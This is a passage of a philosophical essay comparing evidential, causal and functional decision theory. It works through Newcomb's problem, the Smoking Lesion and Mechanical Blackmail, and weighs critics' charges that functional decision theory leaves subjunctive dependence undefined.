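# Precision, axioms and simplicity against verdicts about cases in decision theory

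## Three decision theories and the formal merits they claim

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices ought to depend on what she believes and what she wants. The orthodox view is that she should choose the option with the greatest expected utility. Since 1969 philosophers have argued about what that means when someone has predicted her choice. The three rival theories discussed most below are evidential decision theory (EDT), causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT).

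Philosophers usually test decision theories against cases. They describe a choice in detail, ask which option seems rational, and check whether the theory picks it. They also value some theories for formal merits, namely being exact, following from axioms, or being simple. These two standards conflict when a theory with such merits picks an option that looks wrong.

### Credence, utility and expected utility

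A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (she is certain it is false) to 1 (she is certain it is true). A utility is a number for how much she wants an outcome. Only the relative distances between utilities carry information, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates with a holiday example. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To measure how much, we offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale. Its utility is 3/4 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. Both scales describe the same preferences.

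The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The lottery above has an expected utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

The weights need more care when the choice bears on what will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass. The weight on passing has to be the probability that he passes *if he studies*, and the three theories interpret that "if" differently.

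### One formula, three suppositions

All three theories share a formula:

EU(A) = the sum, over every state S, of P(S if A) × U(A and S)

Here A is an option, and the states are the possible ways the relevant facts could be, exactly one of which is actual. To evaluate A, the agent supposes that she chooses it, changes her credences accordingly, and takes the weighted average. The rule for changing the credences is the theory's *supposition*. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, gives formulas for the three theories that differ only in this rule. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) present the dispute the same way in *Functional Decision Theory*, citing the philosopher James Joyce's remark that decision theories disagree about "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated".

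In EDT, P(S if A) is the ordinary conditional probability, P(S and A) divided by P(A). The agent treats "I choose A" as news and asks what else she would believe on hearing it. She should then choose the option that would be the best news. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a page from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where FDT originated, sums up the rule as "choose the most auspicious action".

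On CDT, P(S if A) is the probability that S would hold if the agent were to choose A, with everything her choice cannot affect held fixed. One way to work this out is with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The agent sets her act to A and updates only what can be reached by following the arrows forward from it. Under CDT, she should choose the option with the best expected causal results.

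An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how the two suppositions differ. An agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learned that she had picked up the $1, we would guess that she had a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for one-dollar bills. But if she were to take the $1 instead of the $100, she would end up with $99 less. EDT uses the first kind of reasoning, and CDT and FDT use the second.

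FDT differs from CDT in what the agent supposes. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision as the output of a function, a fixed rule that takes beliefs and goals and returns an action. To evaluate an action A, the agent supposes that this function returns A and adjusts everything that depends on its output, including what happens wherever else the same function is computed. If a calculator works out 6288 + 1048 and shows 7336, a calculator on the other side of the globe will show 7336 for the same sum, although neither influences the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*, because the behaviour of both machines depends on the function they both compute. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*. The rule is to choose the output that would be best if one's decision function had that output wherever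 it is computed. To follow it, the agent has to imagine a mathematical function returning something it does not in fact return, and the theory's proponents admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to do so.

In most choices, the three formulas give the same answer, because the agent's act correlates with the things she cares about only by bringing them about. The student, for example, should study on all three. The formulas can give different answers when something correlates with the agent's choice without resulting from it.

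### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known case of this kind in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent box A that holds $1,000 and an opaque box B. The agent may take only box B or both boxes. A predictor who is right about such choices 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both. Nothing can now change what is in the box.

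| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let a dollar stand for a unit of utility. An agent who follows EDT, and who gives at least some credence to each option, works out the following:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $999,000 for this agent's first sum, which must be a slip, since they give $990,000 for the identical sum under FDT.) With these prizes, EDT favors one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, far below the accuracy assumed here.

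An agent who follows CDT treats the contents of box B as fixed. If her credence that the box is full is p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is. The table gives the same result without probabilities, because the lower row is better than the upper one in both columns. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing.

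On FDT, the agent supposes that her decision function returns "one box". The predictor predicted her choice by modelling that function, so on this supposition box B is full with probability 0.99. If she supposes instead that the function returns "two boxes", the probability is 0.01. The expected payoffs are the same as on EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so she takes one box. Her reason differs from the EDT agent's, and the difference matters in another case below.

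One-boxers point out that people who reason as they do nearly always leave with a million. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a problem could do that. They imagine a predictor who pays only people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, which would be no reason to adopt that rule. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because she responds only to which boxes the agent will take, not to how the agent decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a further causal reply: it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, and still irrational to leave $1,000 behind once the boxes are in place. This explains why one-boxers get rich without granting that their choice is right, though it is odd for CDT to approve a disposition and condemn the act it produces.

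### The Smoking Lesion

A case from the philosopher Brian Skyrms (1980) counts against EDT, whereas the payoffs in Newcomb's problem might seem to favour it. In Skyrms's imaginary case, smoking does not cause lung cancer. Instead, some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. She must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion.

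Suppose that nine in ten smokers and one in ten non-smokers have the lesion. Then 10.8% of smokers escape the cancer, against 89.2% of non-smokers. On EDT, smoking is worth $108,000 + $1,000 = $109,000 and refraining is worth $892,000, so the agent refrains. On EDT, refraining would still be better with a far weaker correlation, as long as smokers were more than about a tenth of a percentage point likelier than non-smokers to have the lesion.

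On CDT, the agent's chance of cancer is the same whether or not she smokes, so smoking is better by $1,000. FDT gives smoking the same advantage. The lesion neither computes nor models her decision function, so her credence that she has the lesion does not change when she imagines the function returning a different output.

Hardly anyone defends giving up a harmless pleasure for the sake of good news, and evidentialists have mostly tried to show that EDT does not require it. The philosopher Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" assumes that the agent can feel her own desire to smoke. She already learns whatever she can about the lesion from that desire, so smoking brings no further bad news. The same argument makes EDT recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which is a difficulty for one-boxers.

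Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differ, although in each the choice is between a sure $1,000 and a million that the agent's act does not cause. They consider a follower of CDT who is offered two binding commitments, one to take a single box, which takes effect before the prediction, and one to refrain from smoking. She would gladly accept the first, because it causes the predictor to expect one-boxing, and refuse the second, because it does nothing for her health. So even by causal standards, the predictor responds to something about her that does not affect the lesion. A causal decision theorist can agree with all of this and still two-box when no commitment was on offer.

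### Verdicts about cases

"She should smoke" is a *case verdict*, a judgement about which option is rational in one described decision problem. The verdict can depend on details of the description. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) lists over a dozen conditions that a situation must meet to count as Newcomb's problem, including that the agent has ample time to think after the boxes have been filled and that she cares only about the money. Neal argues that different ways of realising the problem call for different choices. If the predictor only uses statistical patterns in how people like the agent behave, he thinks it plainly rational to take both boxes. A nearly perfect predictor, he argues, would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, and on some views of consciousness the agent could not then tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. In that situation,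 he says, even CDT recommends one box. Some people who disagree about Newcomb's problem may therefore have different problems in mind.

It is doubtful that all of them do. Neal himself notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus, and a theory that gives one answer to Newcomb's problem cannot agree with everyone when people give opposite answers. The same difficulty can arise for a single person. If she wants to one-box and to smoke, EDT recommends only the first and CDT only the second, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that no rational agent could consistently do both. FDT recommends both, but it has a drawback that becomes clear when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent.

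In the *transparent* version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts $1 million in box B if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. Suppose the agent sees both boxes full. Under EDT and CDT, she should take both, since she can see the million and her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. Under FDT, she should leave the $1,000, a verdict Kocurek calls highly counterintuitive.

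| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | two boxes | one box |
| Smoking Lesion | refrain | smoke | smoke |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | two boxes | two boxes | one box |

Yudkowsky and Soares stand by the bottom right-hand entry. They compare it with a case of Derek Parfit's in which a driver will rescue a hitchhiker from the desert only if she can tell that he will pay her $1,000 once they reach town. Many people think that the hitchhiker should pay, even though he is safe by then. In both cases, a benefit of $1,000,000 comes only to those who will later give up $1,000, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. This is a fair point about those two intuitions, but the hitchhiker has, as they acknowledge, made a promise to someone who saved his life, and a person who thinks he should pay for that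 reason can consistently take both boxes. They also count the Smoking Lesion against EDT, although they would say this is because EDT agents end up worse off there, not because the verdict feels wrong.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, holds that Newcomb cases support CDT, that a set of cases devised by Arif Ahmed supports EDT, and that getting all of them right requires a new theory. Horwich (2022), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, doubts that intuitions about familiar decisions can settle the choice between EDT and CDT. His doubt seems reasonable, since the formulas often agree outside puzzles like Newcomb's.

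### Four formal merits

If cases do not settle which theory to prefer, the theories' other qualities may seem to matter more. Yudkowsky and Soares praise FDT as "a single simple decision rule" and credit it with "theoretical elegance, practical feasibility, and philosophical plausibility". They add that it satisfies Joyce's representation theorem, a proof that expected utility fits the preferences of anyone who obeys certain axioms. A theory can have one of these merits without the others.

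A decision theory is *precise* to the extent that it determines which options are rational in a fully described problem. Alphabetical decision theory is perfectly precise, but no reasonable constraint on preferences leads to it.

*Axiomatic grounding* is the support a theory gets from being derivable from general constraints on preference. One such constraint is transitivity, which requires an agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, to like C at least as much as A. Joyce's theorem gives the shared formula above axiomatic grounding even with its "if" left uninterpreted. But the formula lacks precision, because it gives no answer in Newcomb's problem until someone chooses a supposition.

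A theory is *simpler* the fewer independent principles, exceptions and primitive (undefined) notions it needs. Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, left causal relations out of his principles for the sake of parsimony. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory (2013) has an axiomatic foundation but is less simple than expected utility theory, because it needs not just credences and utilities but also a function for the agent's willingness to trade chances of something good for risks of something bad.

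*Tractability* is how easily one can calculate a theory's verdicts or prove things about it. A list that pairs twenty named problems with twenty answers is highly tractable but not simple. A precise theory can also be intractable. Yudkowsky and Soares write exact equations for all three theories but say that solving them would be intractable for an agent whose model had a variable for each of her beliefs.

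These merits do not obviously support a theory in the same way. Tractability makes a theory easier to use, but it is hard to see why that should make its verdicts true. Axioms look more promising, since someone who accepts them and rejects what follows from them contradicts herself. The role of simplicity is less clear. Scientists often prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the data equally well, but a decision theory that conflicts with a verdict about a case fits the data less well than one that agrees with it, unless the verdict is mistaken.

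Philosophers have settled such conflicts both ways. A Stanford dissertation, *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* (1984), grants Jeffrey's theory many merits but still treats Newcomb's problem as a counterexample to it. Yudkowsky and Soares keep FDT in the transparent case and discount the intuition, though mainly because followers of FDT end up richer. Suppose a theory with one of these four merits implies that an option is rational in a fully described problem, but the option looks irrational on reflection. Should we give up the theory or our judgment about the case, and does the merit count for anything in deciding?

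## What functional decision theory leaves undefined

A theory can conflict with our judgment about a case only if it gives a verdict on that case, so precision matters before any other merit. Some critics argue that FDT gives no verdicts at all, because one input to its formula is undefined.

### The formula and its inputs

Yudkowsky and Soares write the rules of CDT and FDT with the arrow diagrams mentioned earlier, which come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An agent's picture of the world has two parts: P, her credences about a set of variables, and G, a graph with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the second depends on the first. The operation do(X = v) sets X to the value v and updates only what the arrows out of X lead to. Write E for an expected value, V for the value of the outcome, and x for what the agent has observed. The two rules are then:

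- CDT: choose the a with the highest E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT: choose the a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

ACT is a variable for what the agent's body does, and OBS is a variable for what she observes. FDT(P, G, x) is a variable for what the FDT function returns when its inputs are these credences, this graph and this observation, which is a mathematical fact. So the agent's model contains a variable for the result of the calculation she is doing. This is harmless, because she can have a variable for a result without knowing its value, and a theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves. Levinstein and Soares summarize the difference between the rules as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

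CDT and FDT also treat observations differently. A CDT agent who sees that box B is full conditions on that fact and then considers only outcomes in which it is full. An FDT agent who sees the same thing intervenes on FDT(P, G, full) rather than FDT(P, G, empty), but she still gives weight to outcomes in which box B is empty and she is choosing on the input "empty". This is why she leaves the $1,000 behind when both boxes are transparent.

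In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent's graph has arrows from the function's output to her act and to the prediction, from the prediction to box B, and from the act and box B to the payoff. Setting the output to "one box" changes the prediction, and her credence that box B is full becomes 0.99. If we delete the arrow from the output to the prediction, setting the output no longer affects box B, and the same formula makes two-boxing better by $1,000.

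The formula does not determine whether that arrow belongs there. In the Smoking Lesion, Yudkowsky and Soares leave the corresponding arrow out. CDT can use one graph for both problems, with the variables renamed, but Yudkowsky and Soares draw a new one for FDT because they think cancer does not depend on what the agent's function returns. They also have to decide how the lesion affects the agent. They suppose that it gives her a taste for smoking, that she would slightly dislike smoking without it, and that she cannot tell which preferences she has. Her model then has two function variables, one for each set of preferences, and the lesion determines which of them controls her act. On this graph, smoking is better by $1,000 times her credence that she has the lesion.

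Yudkowsky and Soares use the idea of subjunctive dependence to guide where they draw arrows. Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows. Her notes depend subjunctively on the sum and causally on the calculator, so causal dependence counts as a special case of subjunctive dependence. A calculator in Tokyo that works out the same sum depends subjunctively on the sum too, with no causal link to Paris. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is mere correlation, since buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. The definition is clear enough in these examples, but it covers systems that compute the *same* function, and a predictor with a rough model of the agent computes a slightly different one. They hold that errors in the model weaken the dependence without removing it, but they do not give a measure of how much.

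"Functional Decision Theory" first considers a more ambitious rule that needs an operation for revising the agent's credences as though any given logical sentence were true. The paper admits that it is not clear how to define such an operation, and its equation avoids needing one by taking the graph as an input. The arrows that leave the function's variable replace the operation, because they specify everything that would be different if the function returned something else. Since the function could no more return something else than 6288 + 1048 could equal 7337, whoever draws the graph has already decided what would follow from a mathematical falsehood.

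Yudkowsky and Soares explain why it does not help to have the agent imagine using a different function, even though that is an ordinary possibility. In Newcomb's problem the predictor modelled the function that the agent really uses, so she would also have to imagine the predictor expecting her to behave as the substitute would. This again requires her to suppose that her real function gives an output it does not give.

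Pearl's method for finding causal arrows lets an experimenter test whether one thing causes another by changing the first and watching the second. This doesn't work for mathematical facts, because nobody can change the value of a sum and watch what calculators do. Yudkowsky and Soares call the search for a comparable method for such cases "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT, and they are not sure that graphs like Pearl's are the right framework for it.

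### Mechanical Blackmail

Once we have a graph, though, the rule is exact. Soares and Benja Fallenstein described a good test case in 2015. A blackmailer has information whose publication would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. To avoid her own loss, she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent receives a letter announcing that the program is running.

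Under CDT or EDT, the agent should pay, since she is now choosing between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. Under FDT, the relevant variable is FDT(P, G, letter). An arrow leads from it to the blackmailer's prediction, which determines whether the program runs and the letter arrives. If the function returns "pay", the blackmailer expects payment and runs the program, and the agent loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", a perfect predictor never runs the program and the agent loses nothing. She should therefore refuse, even after receiving the letter.

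Now suppose that, with probability e, the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from an agent who would refuse. Refusing then has an expected cost of e × $1,000,000, while paying still costs $1,000. Refusing is better if e is below 0.1% and worse if e is above it.

| Chance that she wrongly expects payment | Expected loss from refusing | Loss from paying | What the agent should do under FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
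| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | refuse |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | refuse |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | either |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares work out the 0.09% case and then write that the agent pays if the chance of error is 0.011%, which must be a slip for 0.11%. In general, the agent should refuse if the chance of a mistaken threat is smaller than the demand divided by the damage. If the blackmailer is equally likely to make the opposite mistake and leave a payer alone, paying costs slightly less on average and the threshold is 1 in 1,001.

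All of this depends on the arrow from the function to the prediction. Suppose the blackmailer has never studied the agent and predicts from eye colour, because nearly all blue-eyed people pay. With no arrow from the function to her decision, a blue-eyed agent loses $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing. Under FDT the agent should then pay, even though the letter and the sums of money are the same as before.

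So the critics object to the graph, and they make three charges that are easy to confuse. The first is that FDT is *unfinished*, because each problem has a right graph but nobody has yet explained how to find it. The second is that FDT is *indeterminate*, because for many problems there is no fact about which graph is right. The third is that FDT is *incoherent*, because the supposition that the graph represents makes no sense. Further work could complete an unfinished theory. If FDT is indeterminate, no further work will produce the missing verdicts, though those it gives elsewhere could survive. Incoherence would threaten all of its verdicts, since the agent reaches each one by making such a supposition.

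### Predictors who do not model the agent

Levinstein and Soares discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. They hold that under FDT a blue-eyed agent should take both boxes, because the prediction does not depend on her function. They also discuss a traveller whom Death has promised to meet tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already predicted which she will do. Death might know nothing about how she thinks and just consult an appointment book that lists her whereabouts. They hold that the book's entry does depend on her function, as long as the book is reliable.

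Eye colour and the book are both reliable guides, and neither computes anything. Presumably the difference is that the book would have had another entry if her function had returned another answer, whereas her eyes would still have been blue. This judgment is sensible, but it is about what would follow from a falsehood, and Levinstein and Soares make it before they draw the arrow and have no rule for making it. They concede that there is "as yet no full theory" of such conditionals or of similarity between functions, but say that the right graph is clear in all the cases they consider.

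In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) argues that a correlation matters under FDT only when the other party runs the agent's algorithm or has a representation of it. Most ways of predicting someone involve neither. A predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or how the agent has chosen before, or that she will struggle to leave a green box behind because green is her favourite colour. Under FDT, the agent should then take both boxes. But the intuition in favour of one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on the predictor's methods, so MacAskill concludes that in most versions of Newcomb's problem FDT fails to give the verdict that motivated it.

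The last premise is the weakest. Neal thinks it is plainly rational to take both boxes when the predictor relies on statistics about similar people, and many one-boxers might agree with him about the Scots. Abram Demski, a defender of FDT who commented on MacAskill's draft, also doubts that we should want to take one box in such cases.

Demski also suggests that a prediction from nationality might depend on the agent's function after all. Suppose a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this has something to do with why the agent, who is Scottish, takes two boxes. If she took one box instead, perhaps those other readers would too, and the statistics would shift a little. He concedes that the shift might be too small to change the prediction. MacAskill replies that we cannot tell whether any of this is true without an account of dependence, and he calls FDT a "promissory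 note". He seems right. A childhood fairy tale that inclines people to take two boxes is much like a lesion that inclines them to smoke. If the output of the agent's function affects what the other readers choose, we need an explanation of why it does not also affect whether someone has the lesion.

One possible answer is that the other Scots make decisions and a lesion does not. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues against both this answer and a more obvious one. The more obvious one is to ask what the agent would expect on learning that her function returns "smoke". She would then expect to have the lesion, so she should refrain, and FDT would have become a form of EDT. The first answer would instead have her consider only what she would learn about the outputs of other algorithms. Against this, he imagines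 an algorithm that checks whether she has the lesion and, if she does, both damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her ill health then comes from an algorithm's output, so she should again refrain.

FDT therefore needs a relation between functions that is stronger than correlation but does not require the functions to be identical. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it obvious that there is no privileged relation of this sort, and concludes that FDT gives no clear verdict in any actual case or standard thought experiment. This conclusion is too strong. Refuting two proposals, as he has, does not show that every proposal must fail, and at one point he exempts predictors who run an exact simulation of the agent. In many choices, like the student's choice whether to study, the agent's act also correlates only with what it causes, and the graph is uncontroversial. His argument is much stronger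 for imperfect predictors, such as the one in the standard Newcomb's problem, who is right 99% of the time.

### Between a lesion and a predictor

If FDT treats lesions and predictors differently, there should be a point where one becomes the other. MacAskill starts with a physical process, S, that inclines people to take one box and also causes money to appear in their opaque box. No one is making a prediction, so under FDT the agent should take both boxes. He then has S work through an intermediary, who looks at S, sees that the agent will take one box, and puts the money in. This looks like a prediction, so presumably the agent should now take one box.

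Many cases lie in between. The intermediary might have little or no understanding of what she is doing, or S might gradually become more complicated and more like a thinking predictor. Somewhere in the series, a tiny physical change would switch the right choice from two boxes to one, which MacAskill finds very implausible.

Demski replies that every theory of this kind has thresholds. If one act has an expected value of 0.999 and another has a value of 1, a very small change can reverse their order. The verdict in Mechanical Blackmail also flips, at an error rate of 0.1%, and that isn't strange. But refusing and paying have the same expected cost at that rate, so an agent slightly on the wrong side of it loses almost nothing. In MacAskill's series, by contrast, one-boxing is better by $979,000 ($990,000 − $11,000) with the arrow in place, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 without it. If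 the arrow is either there or not, a tiny change in S moves the comparison by $980,000.

An agent could soften the jump by being unsure whether the arrow belongs. If her credence that it does is c, one-boxing has an advantage of c × $979,000 − (1 − c) × $1,000, which is positive whenever c is more than about 0.1%. She should then take one box unless she is almost certain that S is a mere lesion. This works well if she lacks information about S. But if she knows every physical detail and still cannot say whether S counts as a predictor, her credence would have to be about where an undefined line falls. A theory on which dependence came in degrees would avoid this problem, so defenders of FDT have a reason to look for one.

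### Two calculators

MacAskill also denies that there is any fact about whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm, even when she simulates the agent. He imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign land that works in the same way, except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the sign has its usual meaning there, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and reports the negative of the answer, and the two compute different functions. If the people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two compute the same function in different notations. The argument then goes:

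1. What an agent should do under FDT depends on whether the predictor's simulation computes the agent's function.
2. A physical process computes a particular function only under some interpretation of its inputs and outputs.
3. Nothing about the process itself favours one interpretation over another.
4. So there is no fact about what the agent should do. On one interpretation she should take one box, and on another she should take two.

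The example supports the second premise more than the first. To draw the graph, we need to know whether a different sum would change the foreign display, and it would, however we read the minus sign. If 6288 + 1048 came to 7337, our calculator would show 7337 and the foreign one −7337. The graph can have an arrow from the sum to each display, with a change of sign for the second. Likewise, if a simulation prints "two" where we would have written "one", we need to know which printout leads the predictor to fill the box. MacAskill believes the same problem would affect any account of when one process depends on another's output, but the calculator example does not show that.

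His other worry is that too many physical processes may count as computing the agent's function. On most accounts, a system runs an algorithm if we can match its physical states to the algorithm's steps, and a single system usually allows many matchings. If some process in the US economy happened to match the agent's function, then imagining a different output would mean imagining a different economy as well as a different prediction. She would have to take those economic differences into account when deciding whether to take a box.

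Philosophers of mind have also argued over this, because if anything can count as running any program, then running the right program cannot be what gives us minds. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system runs every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states. A rock passes through a series of physical states, and we can label them to match the machine's run. David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that these labels cover only what the rock happened to do. To run the machine, a system must also be able to go to the right next state from any of the others, and if the machine's states have several components, separate parts of the system must correspond to them. A rock fails this test, and the economy would almost certainly fail it for any one person's decision function. On Gualtiero Piccinini's view, a system computes only if it is a mechanism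 whose function is to manipulate certain physical states according to a rule, which excludes rocks and economies whatever patterns we find in them.

A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post applied Chalmers's account to the two calculators and decided that they run the same algorithm with different labels. The account also helps with a puzzle in the post. Ann and her double are psychologically identical until they choose, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The double defects. If Ann defects too, they ran the same algorithm, and under FDT she should have cooperated. If she cooperates, they ran different algorithms, and she should have defected. On Chalmers's test, we decide whether two people run the same algorithm by looking at how they work, whereas the puzzle relies on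 what they end up doing. Two deterministic systems that work alike and receive the same inputs cannot behave differently.

His test relies on ordinary claims about what a physical system would do in other circumstances, and it doesn't require any false mathematics. It may therefore settle whether a simulation exactly copies the agent's reasoning, so the charge of indeterminacy looks weak for exact copies. But a predictor with a rough model computes a different function on any account of what it computes, and we would still need to know how closely that function must resemble the agent's.

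### Supposing that a sum comes out differently

Even when she faces an exact copy of herself, the agent has to suppose that her decision function returns an output that it doesn't return. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He knows of no good model for supposing impossible propositions, and he worries about what would follow from such a proposition.

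To prove that there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. In doing so, they accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If agents reason this way about a function that in fact returns "one box", they must accept that if it returned "two boxes", the opaque box would be empty, that it would contain a million, and that it would contain a round square.

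Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", although either that claim or its negation is probably contradictory. This comparison fits an agent who is still deliberating and does not yet know what her function returns, but not the agent they describe elsewhere, who is nearly sure that she will take one box and can still tell us that the box would probably have been empty if her function had returned "two boxes". For her they use a different comparison, that elliptic curves would have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false. Mathematicians may well agree, but by Schwarz's standard they should also accept any other claim about what would follow if the theorem were false.

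The formula itself avoids this problem because Pearl's operation sets one variable and follows the graph's arrows from there, without deriving logical consequences. The problem that everything follows from a logical falsehood arises only when we ask what makes a graph correct, and logical consequence cannot be what makes it correct.

MacAskill raises a related problem about the *nearest* world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Laws of nature depend on mathematics, so when he tries to imagine such a world, he imagines one without atoms or anything of value. An agent who did the same would find every option worthless except the one her function actually returns. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that she need not imagine a complete world, since they compare her hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which can leave almost everything out. Some conditionals about impossible things also sound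 better than others. "If the sum were 7337, the calculator in Tokyo would show 7337" seems right, but "if the sum were 7337, the calculator in Tokyo would be green" does not. This is some evidence that people judge such conditionals by a principle that nobody has yet stated. If they do, FDT would be unfinished rather than incoherent.

Schwarz also doubts that the agent's revised credences are still probabilities. The agent presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, since she could not calculate anything if she began to wonder whether 0 = 1. But those axioms entail that her function returns "one box", and she is now certain that it returns "two boxes". This violates the laws of probability, which require her to be certain of whatever follows from her certainties. Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial answer, which is that the agent uses hypotheticals to evaluate acts but never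 believes them. The numbers assigned to the variables in the graph also obey the laws of probability, but only because the model treats mathematical facts as if they were logically independent of one another. The answer also makes it hard for Yudkowsky and Soares to claim the support of Joyce's representation theorem, which, as Schwarz points out, assumes that supposing an option keeps the agent's credences coherent.

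His remaining question is which of the function's other outputs stay the same when we suppose that FDT returns A in a certain problem. We are used to supposing that a particular event happens at a particular time, but this hypothesis covers every occasion on which anyone applies FDT to that problem, and it leaves open what FDT returns in others. If those outputs could change too, an agent would sometimes have to choose an act because of the advantages of choosing a different act in a different problem.

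The formula has a separate variable for each input, so it seems to treat the outputs as independent. When the agent with transparent boxes changes her function's output on seeing a full box, her expectation of what she would do on seeing an empty one stays the same. But Yudkowsky and Soares end their paper with an example in which outputs on different inputs move together. Someone values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a gym session at $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that under FDT she should go this week, because if there are no relevant differences between this week's decision and next week's, she should assume that both will come out the same way. The two inputs will still differ, since next week she will have new memories and observations.

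In a case from Schwarz, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT returned "no children", the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT he should have children. This follows only if the father's and son's choices are outputs of the same function on the same input, or on inputs that are close enough.

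Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that agents do not need to evaluate such conditionals in general, only to answer questions like "how would this predictor's prediction change if my function returned something else?", and that people are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them. This is plausible for the blackmailer. It helps less with the gym and the father, where nobody is predicting anyone. If inputs have to match exactly, the son's decision is not linked to his father's, but then the gym-goer's decision is not linked to her decision next week, and the decisions of twins whose memories differ in one detail are not linked either. If inputs need only be similar, we need to know which differences matter, and the FDT paper gives no test for that.

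## Attempts to define subjunctive dependence exactly

FDT lacks a rule that determines what else would change if the agent's function returned a different output, and several writers have tried to supply one. Two tests help judge their proposals.

A rule for subjunctive dependence passes the *lesion test* if it implies that a reliable predictor's prediction depends on the agent's choice, but that whether she has a lesion that inclines her to smoke does not.

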